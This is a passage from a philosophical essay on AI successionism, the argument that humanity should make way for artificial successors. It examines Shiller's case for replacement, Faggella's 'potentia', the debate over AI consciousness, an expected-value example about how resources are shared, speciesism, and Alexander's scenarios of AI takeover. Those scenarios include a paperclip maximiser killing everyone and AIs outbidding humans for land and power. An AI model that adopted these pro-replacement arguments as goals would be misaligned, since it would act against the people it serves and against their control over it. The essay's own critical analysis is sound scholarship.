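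The speed of AI makes it difficult to go slowly. Moderately enhanced people would still think at human speed, while Agar's external tools would keep improving until they did most of the thinking. His position protects what people value about human life, but it can't by itself keep people in charge of much more capable machines. That would depend on how we build and govern the machines.

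## The moral argument for replacement

A few philosophers doubt that humanity should survive, let alone stay in charge of much more capable machines. If machines could live much better lives than ours, it might be generous to let them take our place. Derek Shiller's 2017 *Bioethics* article, "In Defense of Artificial Replacement", makes the most careful case for this view. He guessed that by the end of the century people would be able to build minds that equal or surpass their own in every kind of thinking, and he concluded that humanity should then arrange its own extinction.

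### Shiller's premises

The argument needs six premises. Shiller states the first five more or less openly and defends the sixth when he answers objections.

1. We should make later generations much better off whenever the sacrifice this asks of us is fairly small, even if different people will come to exist as a result.
2. We will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we want, including consciousness.
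3. We will be able to leave out the faults that spoil human lives, so artificial creatures could have significantly better lives than ours.
4. Resources are finite, and artificial creatures would get more well-being out of them than humans do.
5. Humanity can die out at a comparatively low cost to the people alive at the time.
6. Nothing else of enough value to outweigh the gain would disappear with us.

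Therefore, once we can make such creatures, we should engineer our own extinction and leave our resources to them.

Shiller calls the first premise the Future Beneficence Principle. He derives it from the common belief that it is wrong to make ourselves a little better off when future generations would lose far more. This belief is puzzling in cases like climate change. If people keep burning coal, different couples will meet and have children at different times, and after a century or two the inhabitants of the hotter world will be people who would never have existed in the cooler one. As long as their lives are worth living, none of them can complain that the coal made them worse off. This is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in 1984. Since hardly anyone concludes that burning the coal is fine, our duties to the future seem to concern how well people will live, whoever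 they turn out to be.

The duty to benefit follows from this with little further argument. If our choices determine which people will exist, we can't lower the well-being of any particular future person. A rule against lowering well-being can then only forbid choosing the worse of two futures, which is the same as requiring us to choose the better one. Shiller adds that almost every large policy does both good and harm in the distant future, so if only the harm counted, we could hardly do anything.

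These arguments show that benefits to the future must count for something, but they don't show that a benefit counts as much as an equal harm. Someone who gives harms twice the weight of benefits can still approve of most policies, but would require a larger benefit before accepting a sacrifice. Even so, doubling the weight of harms isn't enough to reject replacement if artificial lives would be vastly better, as the second and third premises suggest.

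Shiller supports the third premise by arguing that evolution shaped us to survive and reproduce, not to live well. We age, fall ill and die. We want things we can't have, act against our own interests, and are cruel to each other for trivial reasons. An engineer starting from scratch could leave out these flaws. Shiller also draws on the philosopher Julian Savulescu's argument that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one with the best expected life. Savulescu had embryo selection and similar choices in mind, but Shiller sees no reason not to apply the same advice to an artificial child if it would have a better life than any embryo.

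His conclusion is milder than the word "extinction" suggests. He rules out force and does not ask anyone to commit suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, or people could raise artificial children in place of biological ones. He leaves open whether this would be a duty, and allows that people may have a right to biological children anyway. But in a footnote he says that a stronger conclusion is about as plausible, that we should end all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much.

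The last humans might be lonely and despairing, which would threaten the fifth premise. Shiller answers that they would have each other and their artificial offspring for company. Danaher offers some support for this reply in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, where he argues that artificial offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after our deaths. Many of the things people work for, such as a cure or a body of scholarship, would matter less to them if nobody came afterwards. Danaher's argument gives people a reason to create artificial offspring, but not to stop having biological children.

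### Which premise each objection denies

Some people reject the third premise, that artificial lives would be better, because they think struggle and imperfection make human lives good. Shiller agrees that a life without obstacles might be empty, but argues that if obstacles are good, we can build creatures that face them, including ones that look for love and mostly fail because of their own insecurities. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if humans already had exactly the right amount of misery. We don't act as if we did, since we teach children to manage money well even though financial trouble might make them value solvency more later.

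This is a good answer to people who praise human frailty, but it assumes that the makers of an artificial mind can choose its character. At present, developers train AI systems on huge amounts of data, much of it human writing, and then test them to find out how they behave. They can push a system towards kindness or patience, but they don't yet have the precise control over its character that the third premise depends on. A mind that learned from us might also pick up the faults Shiller wants to leave behind.

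Transhumanists would rather improve humans than replace them. They can accept that artificial lives would be better than present human lives but deny that they would be better than enhanced human lives. Shiller replies that starting from scratch will probably be easier than repairing a body that wasn't designed for repair, and the slow progress of genetic enhancement and brain implants supports him. But if the whole future matters, a delay of a few centuries makes very little difference, so he also needs his fourth premise, about resources. Human bodies require farmland, space and property, so even perfected humans would use a lot of resources. Uploads, though, would need no farmland. If uploading works and people survive it, enhanced humans could need roughly as few resources as AIs, and the transhumanist objection would be much stronger than Shiller allows.

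Others value humanity for adding to the world's diversity, as we value gorillas and blue whales. They deny the sixth premise, that nothing important enough would disappear with us. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could vary far more than humans do, and that it may be unfair to create beings with worse lives just for variety. He also concedes that we could keep a "token number" of humans in small communities. He treats this as a detail, but it contradicts his thesis that humanity should go extinct.

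The fifth premise is more doubtful than Shiller allows. Many people want their families and their species to continue, and they would count the end of humanity as a serious loss even if the last generation lived comfortably. Shiller regards such attachments as a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race, that we should set aside when judging the argument. He may be right, though others hold that humans may reasonably favour humanity. Either way, giving up something one is biased towards can hurt a great deal, and that hurt should count against replacement.

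At the end of the article, Shiller lists three ways sceptics could reject his conclusion. They could deny that we could create artificial minds or know that we had, which he calls "a very reasonable stance", especially for those who say that we could never know. They could hold that humans have some value that nothing could replace, but he can think of no candidate except naturalness, and thinks it arbitrary to make that a chief virtue. Or they could say that we owe future generations very little, which he considers an extreme view with few adherents.

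### Faggella's flame and Laine's forest

Shiller wants creatures who enjoy things we already recognise as good, such as love, novels and mathematics. Daniel Faggella thinks this is too modest. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to just one of the torches that have carried it. Single cells gave rise to animals with senses and feelings, and some of those animals acquired language and music. At each stage, living things became capable of goods that earlier ones could not have imagined. Faggella expects that most of what is valuable is likewise beyond our imagination, and he mocks the hope of keeping human-like beings in charge forever as an "Eternal Hominid Kingdom".

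He calls what grows along the way "potentia", a word from Spinoza. It means roughly all the physical and mental powers a thing can use to keep itself going and pursue its ends. A worthy successor would have far more potentia than we do. In his essays and talks, Faggella says it must also be conscious and autopoietic, which means that it keeps remaking itself and can bring new powers and experiences into existence. He doesn't think power alone would make an AI a worthy successor, and he has called the current race to build powerful AI reckless. The Trajectory's *Joscha Bach*, an episode of his podcast, introduces its series as a search for posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". So he is asking for control succession as well as experiential succession.

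Even sympathetic readers are unsure what "potentia" means. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, writes that he used to believe in this kind of succession and still finds the arguments compelling, though he now disagrees. As far as he can tell, potentia is "the spark of life", and the argument is that we have a moral duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside. Whether potentia is a spark of life or a set of powers matters, because a machine that felt nothing could be superb at surviving and expanding, and so have enormous potentia in the sense of powers. Only Faggella's separate requirement that the successor be conscious ensures that anyone benefits.

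The image of the flame also makes replacement seem gentler and more necessary than it is. When one torch lights another, the first can keep burning. People who want consciousness to spread to new kinds of mind therefore need another reason to want it to end in the old ones. Shiller's premise about scarce resources is the obvious candidate.

Samuel, whom Torres quotes, defines AI successionists as people who expect AIs to become our "moral superiors" and so think it wrong even to align them with human values. A morally superior AI might be a better judge of right and wrong than we are, which would be a reason to trust its decisions, or it might be capable of much richer experiences, which would be a reason to give it resources. An AI could have either trait without the other, so one with much richer experiences than ours might still make terrible decisions.

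The writer Rudolf Laine attacks a style of reasoning he finds in Faggella and other successionists. Suppose you are walking in a forest and someone offers to replace it with plastic plants and drones. You say you like real plants, and when he asks why, you mention that they grow, smell nice, rustle in the wind and have bugs living in them. He promises plastic plants with more of each property and calls your attachment to the old forest backward. Laine thinks you would be right to refuse, because your list was never complete. It is even harder to say exactly what is good about happiness or love, so if an AI increased every property we had named, we could still lose what we cared about. If people kept choosing the new version once they had it, that wouldn't prove it was better, since people also keep choosing fentanyl.

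His second objection is that each measure people in the technology industry propose as the source of all value gives an absurd answer at its maximum. If an object's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it, random noise is the most complex thing there is. Entropy is highest when everything has dispersed into a cloud of gas, and its opposite, negentropy, is highest in a motionless universe at absolute zero. Laine suspects that "intelligence" seems to do better only because nobody has defined it precisely enough to find its absurd maximum. He thinks Faggella avoids the problem by inventing his own word.

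One reader of Laine's essay pointed out that plastic is an unfair example, because a better forest is easy to imagine. It might have fireflies but no ticks, and trees as big as redwoods, with natural handholds for climbing and gardens growing in the soil on their branches. The forests that Americans love today are already poor replacements, since loggers have cut 96 per cent of the old redwoods on the West Coast. Still, the reader would not want the new forest everywhere, because variety also has value. Another reader argued that potentia could describe a process in which life grows more varied and respects the individuality of those taking part, including humans, rather than a single quantity to maximize. That idea is attractive, but it is hard to see how a process that has to respect individual humans could justify their disappearance.

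The first reader also described a succession that isn't meant to maximise anything. In fifty years a woman might know an AI so well, and find it so compassionate and wise, that she would rather leave it her place in the world than have children. She would be relying on ordinary affection and judgement. Laine's objections don't apply to her choice, and they don't refute every form of successionism. But she would be choosing only for her own line of descent, and her neighbour could choose differently.

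Laine's objection applies less to Shiller than to Faggella, because Shiller allows that well-being can have many ingredients and that some imperfection can even add to it. But he still has to compare artificial and human lives overall and judge one kind significantly better, and that comparison is less certain the stranger the creatures are.

### Whether anybody would be there

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described the worst outcome, a society richer and more intricate than any on Earth today in which nobody is conscious and nobody's welfare counts. He called it "a Disneyland without children". From outside, it might look just like the utopia Shiller hopes for, with busy laboratories and a great deal of new art. But if humanity had made way for it, we would have given up everything for the benefit of no one. The argument for replacement therefore depends on whether the successors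 would be moral patients, and nearly everyone who makes it thinks that depends on whether they would have experiences.

In a footnote, Shiller briefly argues that they could. The brain seems to produce behaviour through signals between neurons. If engineers can build parts that do what neurons do, they should be able to build a creature that acts as we do, and we would then face considerable pressure to believe that it feels as we do. He admits that this is debatable. The argument also applies best to something built like a brain, and today's language models are built quite differently.

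Researchers have not settled whether any existing AI is conscious, partly because they disagree about consciousness in humans. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published an experiment on 256 people that tested two leading theories, global workspace theory and integrated information theory. Supporters of the theories had agreed in advance what each one predicted, and the results contradicted important predictions of both. People who accept different theories can agree on every other fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it is conscious. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and a suitably organised AI might do the same. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, so a program on ordinary computer chips would have almost no consciousness,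 however well it behaved.

In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and their colleagues tried to work around this by listing indicators of consciousness from several theories. They judged that no system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the indicators. In October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models could report on their own internal states. He inserted a pattern representing a concept into a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept in about a fifth of the trials. This is evidence of a narrow and unreliable kind of self-monitoring, and Lindsey did not claim it showed that the model had experiences.

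What an AI says about its own feelings is weaker evidence still. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6, when asked, put the chance that it was conscious at 15 to 20 per cent. But the model had learned from an enormous amount of human writing about consciousness, and further training had shaped how it talked about itself. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed a test that asks a machine about ideas like reincarnation and swapping bodies, which a being without experiences should find hard to grasp. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024, *Human Extinction and AI*) think that advanced language models could easily pass unless their training prevented it, and that passing would still leave doubt about whether they were conscious. Any probability that someone assigns to AI consciousness in 2026 therefore depends mostly on which theory of consciousness they think is right.

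Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal for successors is much narrower than Shiller's. They believe that humans have absolute intrinsic value and that we should prevent our extinction. But if climate change or an incurable virus made extinction unavoidable, they suggest leaving behind humanoid robots that each learn to imitate a particular person, including that person's voice, memories, tastes and affections. The idea comes from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans for a robot to replace her dying daughter. A machine-learning system would help choose which people to copy and which of their traits to leave out. A sudden catastrophe such as a nuclear war would leave no time for this unless people had already prepared the robots.

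Lavazza and Vilaça expect these robots would probably not be conscious, but think a world of such robots would still keep part of its value. The robots could treat each other well, even if they had no moral feelings. They might also restart life from chemical ingredients and guide it back towards beings like us. Lavazza and Vilaça conclude that the robots would have a new kind of value, between that of a tool and that of a person.

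In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler (2024) replies that the money and effort would be better spent on preventing extinction. He is especially doubtful about the plan if the threat is a hostile AI, because that AI might also stop the robots. A friendly AI strong enough to protect the robots should be able to protect humans too. But Erler accepts that prevention may fail and that having no fallback could be irresponsible.

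He then asks what the fallback would be worth. On some theories of personal identity, a robot with your memories and intentions would be you even if it felt nothing, so you could survive the extinction of humanity as an unconscious machine. Erler thinks this is coherent but isn't persuaded by the assumptions behind it. He asks how many people would want extra years in a state like sleepwalking, even if they wrote or played chess brilliantly throughout. He also imagines a world where systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, keep advancing science, ethics and culture while nobody is aware of any of it. He doubts this world would have much value, and suggests reading the proposal as a reason to look into building conscious successors.

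Erler is persuasive about robots that only imitate the behavior of a good society. He says little about robots that bring back sentient life, which would be very valuable if they succeeded. But robots built for that purpose would be more like a seed bank with good laboratory equipment, and they would have no need to sound like someone's child.

Some people reject the consciousness condition. *In the infinite game there is no win condition*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that what is good for any agent is more agency, meaning more options and choices. It includes agents that feel nothing, which it calls "blindminds". An unfeeling agent can succeed or fail at its goals, but so can a chess program, and few people think they wrong it by winning. The essay concedes that, by the standards of those who value sentience, life as a blindmind is similar to being dead. If its claim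 is right, the successors' lack of feeling would no longer defeat the case for replacement, but giving them our place on that basis would be a very large risk.

### How much to give up

A simple example shows how large the gamble is and how little of it anyone needs to take. The numbers are an illustration and not an estimate. Suppose that humans using all available resources would produce value 1. AIs using the same resources would produce value k if they have experiences, which has probability p, and otherwise nothing. The expected value of replacing humanity is then pk, so replacement beats an all-human future whenever pk is greater than 1. If humans keep a share h of the resources and AIs get the rest, the expected value is

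h + (1 − h)pk

With k = 100 and p = 0.5, the possibilities look like this:

| Future | Value if AIs have experiences | Value if they don't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans use everything | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AIs use everything | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Humans keep 0.1% | 99.901 | 0.001 | 49.951 |

Going from an all-human future to one in which AIs have 99.9 per cent of the resources raises the expected value by 48.951. Taking the last 0.1 per cent from humans adds only 0.049. Someone who cared only about expected value would still take that last share, so the example doesn't prove that extinction is wrong. But nearly all of the gain comes from giving successors a large share, and almost any other consideration, such as the wishes of the people alive at the time, would justify leaving humans the rest. Keeping Shiller's token communities would barely reduce the value of his utopia.

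Whether 0.1 per cent is generous depends on the total. A thousandth of what humanity uses today would support about eight million people at present standards, while a thousandth of the Sun's output would be around two million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

The example assumes that value rises in proportion to resources. If each additional unit of resources adds less value than the last, the best plan always leaves something for humans. For instance, if the value each group produces rises with the square root of its resources and the other numbers stay the same, the ideal human share is about 0.04 per cent. The example also assumes that the transition does no harm. A war over the handover, or the grief of people who didn't want it, would count against any large transfer, including one that left humans their reserve.

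Waiting would also make sense if it could settle whether AIs have experiences. We could then replace ourselves if they do and carry on if they don't. The expected value would be 50.5, minus any value lost because of the delay. In this example, the information is worth ten times as much as the last 0.1 per cent of the resources.

The factor k is more troubling because, if it is large enough, even a tiny chance that AIs have experiences will justify replacing us. If k is a million and p is one in ten thousand, replacement again scores 100 to humanity's 1, although the successors would almost certainly feel nothing. Most people would regard that as a flaw in the method. Laine could also fairly ask what quantity would be a million times greater.

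Population ethics, the study of how to compare futures that contain different people, offers several answers. On the total view, the best future is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. AIs could then reach k = 100 by having lives a hundred times better than ours, or by having lives as good as ours and being a hundred times as numerous. This view is the most favourable to replacement, but it leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of AIs whose lives were barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of people who were all flourishing.

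On the average view, only average well-being matters. If AIs were cheaper to run than people but no happier, replacing us with them would achieve nothing. If they were happier, replacement would be an improvement, and even a few surviving humans would lower the average slightly.

Person-affecting views change the conclusion most. On a strict version, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for some particular individual. An AI that we never build isn't harmed by missing out on a happy life, so the happiness it would have had is no reason to build it, and the factor k no longer matters. Only the effect on those who already exist counts, and replacement is wrong if it would make them worse off. But the view gives unborn humans no more claim to exist than unbuilt AIs, so if everyone alive were content to be among the last people, it would offer no objection to extinction.

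The strict version also makes it hard to explain what is wrong with burning the coal, so Shiller thinks few will want to escape his argument this way. A moderate version makes this easier to explain. On that version, we have no reason to create extra happy beings, but if some beings or other are going to exist, we should prefer those who will have better lives. Since somebody will presumably inhabit the future, this restores much of the case for artificial successors, though their numbers alone would no longer be a reason to prefer them.

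Even the strict version has to count AIs' interests alongside everyone else's once the AIs exist and can feel. A company would have no reason to build a million conscious AIs for the AIs' own sake, but once built, they would have a claim to a share of the world's resources. They could receive that share without the rest of us disappearing.

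## Whether humans may favour humanity

If conscious AIs would have a claim to a share of the world's resources, anyone who still wants most of it to go to humans has to explain why. Page thought Musk had no explanation and was simply a speciesist. The philosopher Peter Singer made that word famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he was writing about cows and chickens. Applied to AI, the charge goes like this:

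1. If two beings are alike in every morally relevant respect, their interests count equally.
2. Belonging to a particular species, or being made of flesh, is not a morally relevant respect.
3. So if an AI is like a human in every respect that matters, giving the human's interests more weight is bias.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step, so the argument is about the second. Even if the charge is sound, it supports successionism much less than Page seems to have thought. It applies only to AIs that have interests, and it gives nobody a reason to create them. It also supports protecting humans, because a person's interest in staying alive would count as much as an AI's. To argue from equality to replacement, a successionist must also claim that the AIs' lives would be better or more numerous, as Shiller does.

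The moral philosopher Shelly Kagan found Singer's charge compelling for years before he came to doubt it. In *What's wrong with speciesism?*, Kagan (2016) argues that Singer failed to show that speciesism is a mere prejudice, and that most of us aren't speciesists anyway. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering* recounts a lecture in which he used the example of Superman, who belongs to another species but whom nobody values less for it. Kagan thinks we favour persons, meaning roughly beings who are aware of themselves and have plans for their lives. He calls his view modal personism because it also covers beings who could have been persons, such as a human born with severe brain damage. This may explain why we put a child before a mouse, but it doesn't support putting a child before a conscious AI with plans of its own, because that AI would be a person too.

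Kagan's criticism of Singer is more useful to defenders of humanity. *Nouvelle publication de F. Jaquet, « What's Wrong with Speciesism »*, a notice from the animal ethics research group GREEA, presents it as a dilemma. Singer might mean that similar interests always count equally, but this seems to have counterexamples, since a murderer's wish to leave prison may deserve less weight than an innocent prisoner's. Or he might mean that they count equally unless the beings differ in some relevant way, but then he has only assumed that species is not a relevant difference. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer replies that Kagan has misconstrued him. He still holds that bias towards our own species is in important respects parallel to racism and sexism, so much of the dispute depends on how close that parallel is.

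Defenders of humanity often treat three separate replies as one: that we may be loyal to our own kind, that humanity is valuable and already exists, so it shouldn't be replaced even by something better, and that living people have rights. A person can accept any one of these and reject the others, and each is an argument against a different threat to humanity.

### Loyalty to our own kind

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, makes the case for loyalty to humanity in "Why I am not a successionist". Successionists usually ask her why her definition of value should arbitrarily require biological humans. She agrees that such a definition would be hard to justify but says she doesn't need one. She prefers her own kind as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She would not kill or sterilise her relatives to make way for smarter, kinder and happier people.

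She would accept a very gradual improvement of humanity in which each generation gives rise to the next and endorses it, and she compares this to our evolution from apes. She contrasts it with a planet where chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become wise and good, then peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. She even leans towards letting someone edit her, gene by gene, into her own remote descendant, provided she could reflect on each step. Her loyalty therefore depends more on descent than on the present human form, and it excludes a newly trained AI, however admirable. She would think it worth trying to build a good successor if extinction were nearly certain anyway, but she rejects choosing one over our own descendants.

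Panickssery says that biology hardwired her preference for humanity into her. A reader replied that he has a hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose him and works hard to suppress it. He is right that a preference's origin doesn't justify it. A better defence is that love of one's family usually survives careful thought, while the urge to hurt one's opponents usually doesn't. But people also used to think their racial loyalties were natural and proper, so love of humanity has to survive careful thought too.

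The comparison with family also limits what loyalty can justify. A father may pay for his own daughter's piano lessons when the money would do more good for a stranger's child, but he may not steal from the stranger's child to pay for them. If humans may favour humanity in the same way, they may decline to step aside for better minds, but they may not treat conscious AIs however they like.

The moral philosopher Bernard Williams wrote the best-known defence of putting humans first, *The Human Prejudice*. He thinks many critics wrongly suppose that people who put humans first believe humans matter most in the universe as a whole. Williams thinks there is no such thing as mattering to the universe, and that the preference need only express that humans are more important to us. Samuel takes the same view in Vox, where she answers the successionists by writing that value is "always value to someone".

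This clears people like Musk of one mistake, but it doesn't show that they are right. Page's view that digital minds matter as much as people is also a judgement from a human point of view. If there is no cosmic ranking of values, Musk can't appeal to one to place his values above Page's.

Some utilitarians judge actions by imagining a completely impartial observer who takes in all the suffering in the world and cares about all of it equally. Williams thinks that anyone who really did this, even for a few seconds, would find it unendurable and would annihilate the planet if they could. He means this as a reason to abandon the ideal of complete impartiality. Shiller's footnote about ending all animal life comes close to accepting the annihilation instead, which is a little alarming.

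Williams points to two differences between favouring humanity and racism. First, racists rarely thought that "he's black" was a sufficient reason by itself. When they had to defend themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or character. But when we hear that there are human beings in a burning building, we send help for that reason alone. Second, animals can't argue with us. A white man who thinks the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because they can answer him and have views about how to treat him. Williams says that with animals, how we should treat them is the only question there could be.

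The second difference holds for cows but not for the minds Page meant. A language model can already produce an argument about its own treatment, whether or not it has any experiences, and a conscious AI could make one sincerely. Williams allows for this when he writes that if intelligent aliens arrived on Earth, anyone who thought the only question was how we should treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem.

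Williams's remaining defence is loyalty to a group. If the aliens threatened to absorb us, some people would organise under the banner "Defend humanity", and Williams compares them to Basque separatists. He notes that critically minded people tend to approve of group loyalty in subordinate groups and distrust it in dominant ones, and he doesn't claim that it is always good. By that standard, judgements of loyalty to humanity could change quite quickly. Companies now own AI systems and can copy, alter or delete them. If any of those systems could suffer, "humans first" would be the slogan of a dominant group. If AIs later ran the economy and the armed forces, humans trying to keep a place for themselves would look more like speakers of a small language trying to keep it alive.

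We also judge loyalty to a nation and loyalty to a race differently. Few people condemn a small country that refuses to merge with a larger and better-governed neighbour. But most of us condemn a man who wants his country to stay white, even if he says he wishes nobody harm and merely prefers his own kind. His feelings may be as strong and as natural to him as Panickssery's are to her. His view is wrong partly because we can learn almost nothing from skin colour about how a person lives or what she cares about, so his loyalty depends on imaginary differences. The differences between a human and an AI with no body, childhood or natural death are real, and they affect nearly everything we value.

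That is a good answer for the AIs people are likely to build soon. But it makes loyalty depend on a shared way of life, so it would weaken as an AI came to share more of that life. Suppose a robot grew up in a family, fell in love and mourned its dead. Someone who still gave its interests less weight because of what it was made of would be hard to distinguish from the man who wants his country to stay white. According to Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?*, which defends Williams, Julian Savulescu makes a similar objection, that Williams underestimates how much favouring humans resembles racism and sexism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. Loyalty is a weak reply to the exact charge of speciesism, which concerns minds that are alike in every relevant respect, but it is a much stronger reason not to hand the world to minds that don't share our way of life.

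### Keeping what is already here

Loyalty gives reasons only to those who belong to the group. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a reason that outsiders could share. His paper "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011) defends a bias in favour of existing valuable things. Someone who only wants to maximise value sees nothing wrong with destroying a valuable thing if something at least as valuable replaces it. Cohen thought this misunderstands what it is to value something. If you love a painting, you want that painting to survive, and you wouldn't burn it just to get a slightly better one.

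Cohen distinguished this from personal attachment. He had kept an eraser since he became a lecturer in the 1960s and wouldn't have swapped it for a new one, though nobody else had any reason to care about it. Panickssery's feeling for her family is personal in the same way. Humanity might be more like the painting, which a visitor from another country also has reason to preserve. If so, even an AI with no love for us would have a reason to preserve us, and people could make Cohen's argument to it without asking it to share their loyalties.

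Cohen claimed only a bias, though, and a large enough gain could outweigh it. If artificial lives would be vastly better than ours, a successionist could accept Cohen's whole argument and still favour replacement. It is also less obvious what there is to conserve in humanity than in a painting. Everyone now alive will be dead in about 120 years, and few people think that our children replacing us is a loss like losing a painting. So the valuable thing must be something that passes from one generation to the next, and people disagree about whether it could pass to uploads or AIs. Cohen's argument applies most clearly to destroying humanity in order to build something else, and it gives no reason against building something else alongside humanity.

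Samuel Scheffler asks how much humanity's survival matters to people already alive. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he imagines that you will live to a normal age but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after your death. In another version, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone becomes infertile but nobody dies early. He predicts that many people would lose interest in cancer research, scholarship and political reform, and perhaps even in ordinary pleasures. If he is right, the future existence of strangers matters more to us in some ways than our own survival.

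Scheffler supports this psychological conjecture with imagined cases, so we can't be sure how people would react. It is also doubtful that the strangers have to be human. A cancer researcher needs human patients, but a historian might be happy with artificial readers, and Danaher's case for artificial offspring relies on that possibility. Scheffler's later book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), contains a stronger argument against replacement. He thinks that most of us love humanity itself, and that people who love something don't accept a superior substitute. But this argument again depends on loyalty, which Faggella's applauding audience may not have felt.

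In "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), Johann Frick argues that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake, whatever anyone feels about it. Strict person-affecting views struggle to explain what would be wrong with extinction if everyone alive were content to be among the last people. Frick agrees that the happiness a person would have is no reason to create her, but he thinks humanity as a whole has a value beyond that of its members, much as many people think an animal species does. He mentions our capacities for language, rational thought and morality, and for making and appreciating art and science. On his view, the right response to this value is to keep humanity going, even if the last generation would be content to let it end, but this doesn't require us to produce as many people as possible.

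One objection to Frick is that an AI might have everything on his list of what makes humanity valuable. If humanity is valuable because it reasons and makes art, successors who reasoned better and made better art would seem to preserve that value. Frick can answer with Cohen's point that we should value the particular thing and not merely its good qualities. Together, the two arguments make a decent case against letting humanity die out, though a big enough benefit could still outweigh it. They make almost no case against sharing the universe with AIs, since a fairly small human population could keep humanity going while AIs used most of the universe.

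### Rights and the alien fleet

Most people think a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with her organs. The same kind of right would forbid killing or dispossessing people to make room for happier minds, no matter how many or how happy those minds would be. This reply doesn't depend on favouring our species, so someone who completely rejects speciesism and gives conscious AIs the same rights can still condemn a violent takeover. That makes it the hardest of the three replies for a successionist to resist.

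An objection based on rights gives little reason to oppose a peaceful replacement of humanity. Rights belong to individuals, and people who are never conceived have none. If everyone alive today lived a long, comfortable life and nobody wanted children, humanity would be gone in little more than a century without anyone's rights being violated. Scott Alexander describes a similar outcome in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) and presents it as the optimistic story. AIs and humans live together in peace, and some of them merge. The AIs and cyborgs eventually settle the galaxy and remember their human forebears fondly. The humans stay on Earth or die out, possibly because they preferred sexbots to real relationships.

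AIs could replace humans in many ways that fall between murder and free choice. Alexander relies on rights to life, liberty and property, but property rights protect only what people own. Suppose AIs outbid humans for land and electricity until most people couldn't afford to raise a child. Nobody would have stolen anything, and each sale would have been voluntary. To call this unjust, we would have to say that people have a right to a decent share of the world as well as to what they already own.

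Alexander's pessimistic story is about a paperclip maximiser, an AI that kills everyone because its only goal is to make paperclips. He thinks the default outcome lies somewhere between the two stories, and he lists what would make such an outcome acceptable to him. He wants the AIs to be conscious and to care about art, science and philosophy. Any AI would study physics if it helped with its goals, but an interest in music may be an accident of how human brains work, and ruthless training for a particular goal might eliminate it. He would also be more willing to accept the AIs if they were clearly separate individuals, since a million copies of one model working together might be more like a hive mind than a nation.

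Alexander doesn't expect merging with AI to keep a human element in the future. He points out that people have never merged with their swords or cars, although a surgeon could implant a sword in someone's arm. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, grandmasters working with chess programs could beat programs working alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects any similar period in other kinds of work to end before merging becomes possible.

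Alexander says he would still feel some resistance even if the AIs met all his conditions, and he explains why with an alien invasion. In his example, scientists learn that a huge alien fleet is coming to kill all humans and take our resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams. Alexander bets that even Page would say we should defeat them with a microbe or a computer virus if we could. He doesn't think this would make Page a speciesist, any more than it was racist for Native Americans to object to English colonists wiping them out. He adds that aliens who wanted to kill us would not be as superior as they thought.

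We would fight the alien fleet just as hard if its ships carried humans from some forgotten colony. If the aliens were on their way to exterminate a peaceful race of intelligent octopuses, most of us would want the octopuses to win. Most of us would still want that if the attackers were human, which is the opposite of what we would expect from loyalty to our species. In each case we sympathise with the victims, so our reaction to the fleet is good evidence that people object to aggression and theft, but poor evidence that they prefer humans as such.

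A test of loyalty to the species has to leave out violence. Williams imagines aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence is destabilising, so they painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our other peculiarities. Many people would find this sinister, but that may be because the aliens impose it. Suppose instead that they only offer the change, that anyone can refuse without penalty, and that after 200 years almost nobody has refused and few recognisable humans are left. Any unease we still feel must come from loyalty or from the thought that something valuable has been lost, since nobody's rights have been violated. That unease is probably much weaker than our horror at the fleet, and anyone who cites the fleet to show that humans should inherit the future is relying mostly on our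 horror of genocide.

Williams ends by imagining fair-minded, farsighted aliens who conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until someone removes us. He argues that people who try to rise above every human prejudice couldn't be sure that their reluctance to agree wasn't one more prejudice. The only question left would be "Which side are you on?" Singer has objected that people ask the same question in wars and ethnic conflicts, where it discourages them from thinking about who is in the right. Someone impartial also has a better answer than Williams allows, which is that the aliens have no right to kill people who have done nothing to deserve it. She would say the same if the victims were octopuses.

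Alexander concludes that he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't want to replace us by force. He doubts that such AIs will appear by default. He thinks making a successor we could be proud of takes the same work as making one we could trust to decide humanity's fate.

### Remaining human while changing

People who reject replacement must still decide how much humans may change themselves. In the passage that Vox quotes from *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Pope Leo XIV argues that humans have a duty to remain "profoundly human" because new forms of dehumanisation threaten human dignity. This duty is much stronger than Panickssery's preference because it also applies to people who would rather not remain human. A generation that peacefully and unanimously chose to die out would fail in this duty without violating anyone's rights.

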